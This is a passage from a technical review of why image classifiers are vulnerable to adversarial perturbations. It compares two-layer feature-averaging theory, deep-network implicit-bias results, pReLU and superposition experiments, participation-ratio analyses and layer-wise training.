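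The later directions bear on whether trained networks stay nearly linear, which Bartlett and colleagues left open. An exactly linear ten-class classifier would have at most nine independent directions leading to a boundary, because it compares the correct class with only nine others. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image. In the standard network, even the tenth led to an error within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. Training has evidently bent the boundary around the images, so a theory of random linear functions gets the distance to the boundary roughly right but its shape wrong. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant.

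Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters far more than the architecture, but their evidence supports this only for two closely related residual networks. Their conclusion does fit other results on network size. Larger networks were no more robust in experiments by Vardi and colleagues or by Richardson and Weiss, though Yu and colleagues found that a wider network was slightly more robust under adversarial training. Extra capacity seems to help mainly when the loss rewards robustness.

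No deep architecture in these experiments is robust on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budgets after standard training. Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 failed on every image at an l2 budget of 0.5, and Feng and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 failed on nearly every image at 8/255. The evidence on transformers is weaker because Ma and colleagues retrained only their transformer's final layers. The clearest cases in which a different architecture made standard training robust are still two-layer networks trained on artificial clusters.

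## How far the two-layer results reach deep networks

Two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data are vulnerable to adversarial examples because their neurons learn class averages, and deep image classifiers might be vulnerable for the same reason. The evidence so far is a set of proofs that require strong assumptions, partial theory for deep networks, and a few experiments on real images.

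### The conditions of the proofs

The table compares a typical CIFAR-10 classifier with the conditions in the theorems of Vardi et al., Frei et al. and Li et al. The numbers from the proofs are calculated for ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with constants set to 1 because the theorems don't specify them.

| Condition | In the proofs | In a typical CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster centers | At right angles, or nearly so | Raw pixel values are never negative, so images tend to point in similar directions |
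| Input dimension | At least 10 billion | 3,072 |
| Training examples | At least 10 million | 50,000 |
| Classes | 2 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of initial weights | About 0.000001 or less | About 0.026 for a layer with 3,072 inputs, under the common Kaiming scheme |
| Learning rate | About 0.0000001 or less | 0.2 in Ma and colleagues' SGD runs |
| Training time, if initial weights are not tiny | Unlimited | 200 passes in the same runs |
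| Layers | 2, without normalization or skip connections | 18 or more, usually with both |

Averaging may still occur when these numbers aren't met, since Li and colleagues chose them to make the calculation work and saw averaging under much weaker conditions. The shape of the clusters and the number of classes are more serious problems.

In the cluster model, the noise is equally strong in every direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how real images vary with the participation ratio,

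(Σ λ<sub>j</sub>)² / Σ λ<sub>j</sub>²,

where the λ<sub>j</sub> are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 3,072 if a class varies equally in all 3,072 directions and 1 if it varies in only one. For the images in a CIFAR-10 class, it is about 10. Real variation is therefore strong in a few directions, and averaging does not cancel it as it cancels the noise in the model. An almost linear classifier gets nearly every clustered example right, but on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Richardson and Weiss's linear classifier was less accurate than their network. If a deep network averages anything, it is probably features that its earlier layers have computed, not raw images.

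The number of classes matters because Li and colleagues also proved that a network trained to name each cluster becomes nearly as robust as possible. If each CIFAR-10 class were a single cluster, an ordinary ten-class network should therefore be robust. But Paiton and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 failed on every image at an l2 budget of 0.5. Averaging can explain this failure only if each class contains several clusters or features that the labels do not separate. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks combine many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature.

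### Half of a theorem for deep networks

Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that gradient flow converges to a KKT point for homogeneous networks of any depth. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights and biases by α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α. Vardi notes that a ReLU network, with or without convolutions, is homogeneous if it has no skip connections and no biases after the first layer.

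If all weights and biases in a three-layer network double, and we ignore changes in which neurons are active, the input's contribution to the output grows eightfold because it passes through three layers of weights. A second-layer bias doubles and then passes through one more layer of doubled weights, so its contribution grows fourfold. A skip connection causes the same mismatch by letting a signal bypass a layer.

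Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to networks with such mismatches. Their main condition is

|⟨∇<sub>θ</sub> *f*, θ⟩ − *M f*| ≤ *p*′(‖θ‖),

where *f* is the output, θ the list of weights and biases, and *p*′ the derivative of a polynomial of degree at most *M*. For an exactly homogeneous network, the left side is zero. Here it may grow, but more slowly than the output does. Training must also reach a loss that is low compared with this mismatch. The direction of the weights then converges to a KKT point for a simplified network that keeps only the terms of highest order. In a residual network, those terms come from the path through every layer, so the skip connections drop out of the limit.

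Training approaches that limit very slowly. Cai and colleagues prove that the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to (log *t*)<sup>1/*M*</sup>. For a two-layer network, *M* is 2, so doubling that length takes a fourfold increase in log *t*. For a network whose longest path has 18 layers of weights, it takes a 262,144-fold increase. Practical training also uses finite steps, and Vardi's survey describes experiments in which gradient descent stays near the edge of instability, where the usual convergence analyses do not apply.

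The missing half is a theorem that KKT points of deep networks are fragile. The two-layer proof relies on each hidden neuron's weights combining the positive examples with one sign and the negative examples with the other. For a first-layer neuron *j* in a deeper network, the coefficient of example *x*<sub>i</sub> is instead

λ<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> ∂*f*/∂*z*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the sum inside the neuron's ReLU. The later layers can make this derivative positive for one example and negative for another. The neuron then no longer belongs to one class, and the two-layer argument does not supply a direction of attack.

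The KKT conditions alone are not enough to prove that deep networks are fragile, because they lead to the most robust solution in the two-neuron problem of Smorodinsky and colleagues. Such a proof would therefore also need assumptions about the data.

Theory has made more progress in relaxing the two-class condition. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies data with several classes, in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense. It proves that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features and that adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. The network is convolutional but still has only two layers.

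### Looking for averages in a ResNet

Li and colleagues looked for averaging in the last layers of a ResNet18. They took a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new part. One version learned the ten usual classes, and the other learned to separate airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer from dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For each of the ten classes, they averaged the pretrained network's output and used the result as that class's feature. They then measured the cosines between these features and the weights of the new neurons.

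With two labels, the weights lined up about equally with all five features of their own group and less with the other five. With ten labels, they lined up mainly with one feature each. Li and colleagues averaged the weights of three neurons before measuring, which could make neurons that each detect one class look like averaging neurons. But three such neurons could cover at most three of the five classes, so averaging the weights would not by itself explain a nearly equal match with all five.

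The result applies only to the new layers. Pretraining had already gathered the images of each class together, so the new layers received data much like the clusters in the theory. The experiment does not test whether a deep network averages features while learning them.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch, some with two labels and others with ten, and tested all of them on the two-group task. For MNIST, the groups were even and odd digits. As the l2 budget of the PGD attack grew, the networks trained with ten labels kept higher robust accuracy than those trained with two on both datasets.

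This agrees with the theory, but the test differs slightly from the setting of the theorem. To get a two-way decision from ten outputs, Li and colleagues added up the outputs for one group and subtracted those for the other. Their theorem instead uses a softmax, which suppresses small responses from the wrong clusters. Without it, many small responses can add up to an error. In an ideal model with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, an averaging network fails at a perturbation of about 18. A network with one neuron per cluster and simple sums fails at about 23, while the best classifier withstands almost 39. Most of the predicted gain would therefore disappear in this test, and a large gain on real images would need another explanation.

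Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are not robust at the usual perturbation budgets even with ten labels, but finer labels may help. Li and colleagues cite studies in which labeling the parts of each object substantially improved robustness, which fits their conjecture about features within a class.

### Polynomial ReLU on real images

For their pReLU experiments on MNIST, Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons. They used Adam and initial weights of ordinary size instead of the tiny ones in their theory. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. When *p* = 1, pReLU is ordinary ReLU.

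| Attack budget | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| l2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2, 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

These gains are large, and ordinary accuracy barely falls. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the network with *p* = 4 kept twice the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' convolutional network trained with SGD (31.5%), although the two groups did not use identical attacks. A high power also shrinks many of the gradients that an attacker follows, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check.

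The neurons did not learn individual digits, so Min and Vidal suggest an explanation for the gain other than the cluster theory. They computed the stable rank of the hidden layer's outputs, which estimates how many directions the outputs fill. It was much higher for pReLU than for ReLU, so the hidden layer kept more distinct patterns within each class. pReLU also improved robustness on the task of recognizing all ten digits, where the labels already separate the digits.

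The Caltech256 test used a pretrained ResNet152 as the feature extractor, with its ordinary ReLU and original weights unchanged. Only the two-layer network on top, which sorted the photographs into ten arbitrary groups of categories, used pReLU. Neither experiment therefore shows what happens when every layer of a deep network uses pReLU.

### More features than dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that networks are fragile because of superposition, which means representing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. This works well on ordinary inputs if each feature is absent most of the time. But the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. An attacker can activate many features a little so that their interference adds up on a single target.

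If a layer has *F* times as many features as dimensions and packs them evenly, then, ignoring biases and ReLU, the best attack moves a feature √*F* times as far as pushing on that feature alone does. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2. A single layer would need 100 features per dimension for a factor of 10, although the effect can build up over several layers.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Across 30 networks, they varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. When attacks targeted individual features, the correlation was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition in the same networks.

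This account attributes adversarial vulnerability to a combination of data and algorithm. Feature rarity is a property of the data, and Gorton and Lewis varied it in their main experiment. The number of hidden units is part of the architecture, and training with the standard loss encourages the network to represent more features than it has hidden units.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. On ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step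 attack raised it only to 128. Interference could explain PGD's larger increase, but a successful attack might also add features of the wrong class to those of the right one.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop weak features, which leaves fewer to represent. He used the same kind of small network but made 30 of the 100 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained networks dropped all the weak features and none of the strong ones. Standard training dropped no features at the two highest sparsity levels.

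Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the match is only approximate. His networks reconstruct their inputs, so there is no label for a feature to predict. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 in this setting, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature several times over, and unsurprisingly the networks dropped these features under adversarial training.

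If Elimadi's explanation also holds for real networks, it weakens the ResNet18 evidence, because adversarial training would then reduce superposition as a side effect of dropping fragile features, even if superposition had not caused the fragility.

In the cluster model, a network averages features even though it has enough dimensions and neurons for every cluster. Larger networks, shallow or deep, have also not been clearly more robust than smaller ones under standard training. This counts against the simplest version of the superposition account, in which vulnerability comes from a shortage of space. However, a larger network might also learn more features, so its features might be just as crowded.

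A better test would be to train a network on broad classes and then train a simple classifier to identify their subgroups from the network's hidden layer. The classifier should succeed under superposition, because each subgroup has its own direction, and fail if the neurons have learned only class averages, because they would then respond almost equally to every subgroup.

### The inputs a network accepts

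Salvatore and colleagues explain fragility by the range of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For each class, they started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient steps until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and computed the participation ratio of the resulting images.

For a standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it.

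Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and random images were farther from the sets of inputs these networks accepted. Even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the images looked like real animals only for the classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140).

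The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so the starting images have a participation ratio close to the maximum. If a small change is enough to make a fragile network confident, the final images are still mostly noise and the ratio stays high. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise. Robustness could therefore cause the low ratio instead of resulting from it.

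A set of accepted inputs can also have a high dimension without being close to a given image. Salvatore and colleagues modeled the set as an ellipsoid and calculated that its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 when its dimension is low to about 50 when its dimension is 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas the median distance to the decision boundary of Paiton and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 was little more than 0.1.

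The robust network of Frei and colleagues is a theoretical counterexample. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, its output depends only on the 100 directions of the cluster centers, so changing an input in the other 9,900 directions has no effect on the output. The network still withstands perturbations of size about 50.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the critical factor in adversarial vulnerability is the trained network, rather than the dimension of the images or the number of pixels. They expect other training methods to produce less vulnerable networks, so their account attributes the vulnerability to the learning algorithm. But it describes the result of training without explaining why gradient descent produces it.

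Changing the activation function could distinguish this account from feature averaging. If feature averaging causes the vulnerability, pReLU should make a network robust on clustered data even though the participation ratio stays high. If a high participation ratio is the cause, robustness should improve only when the ratio falls.

### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame end-to-end backpropagation, which adjusts all layers together to reduce the error at the output. Their alternative, first posted in September 2025, trains one layer at a time and then freezes it. Each layer minimizes

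|*d*<sub>F</sub> / *d*<sub>B</sub> − α| + β · L<sub>CE</sub>,

where *d*<sub>F</sub> measures the distances between hidden representations of different classes, *d*<sub>B</sub> measures those within a class, and L<sub>CE</sub> is the usual classification loss, computed with a temporary random output layer. The target ratio α is slightly above 1, which keeps classes apart without collapsing each one to a point.

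Ren and colleagues tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on small grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 images. Their method was about as accurate as backpropagation on unperturbed images. Its accuracy fell more slowly than backpropagation's under the one-step attack and random noise, especially when the classifier used the deeper layers.

If the networks really are robust, that would be evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes from the learning algorithm, because the images stayed the same. But the attacks are too weak to show whether the networks are robust. The networks use tanh units, whose gradients nearly vanish when their inputs are large, so a one-step gradient attack can fail even if adversarial examples are close by. AutoAttack would be a much better test.

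Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to hidden representations that fill fewer directions from layer to layer, but Min and Vidal found that their more robust networks filled more directions. The two findings come from different tasks. To compare the explanations directly, researchers could sort the MNIST digits into a few broad classes and train a network with the layer-by-layer loss, which pulls all the digits of a class together. Merging the digits early should leave the network easy to fool if averaging causes the fragility, but robust if Ren and colleagues are right.
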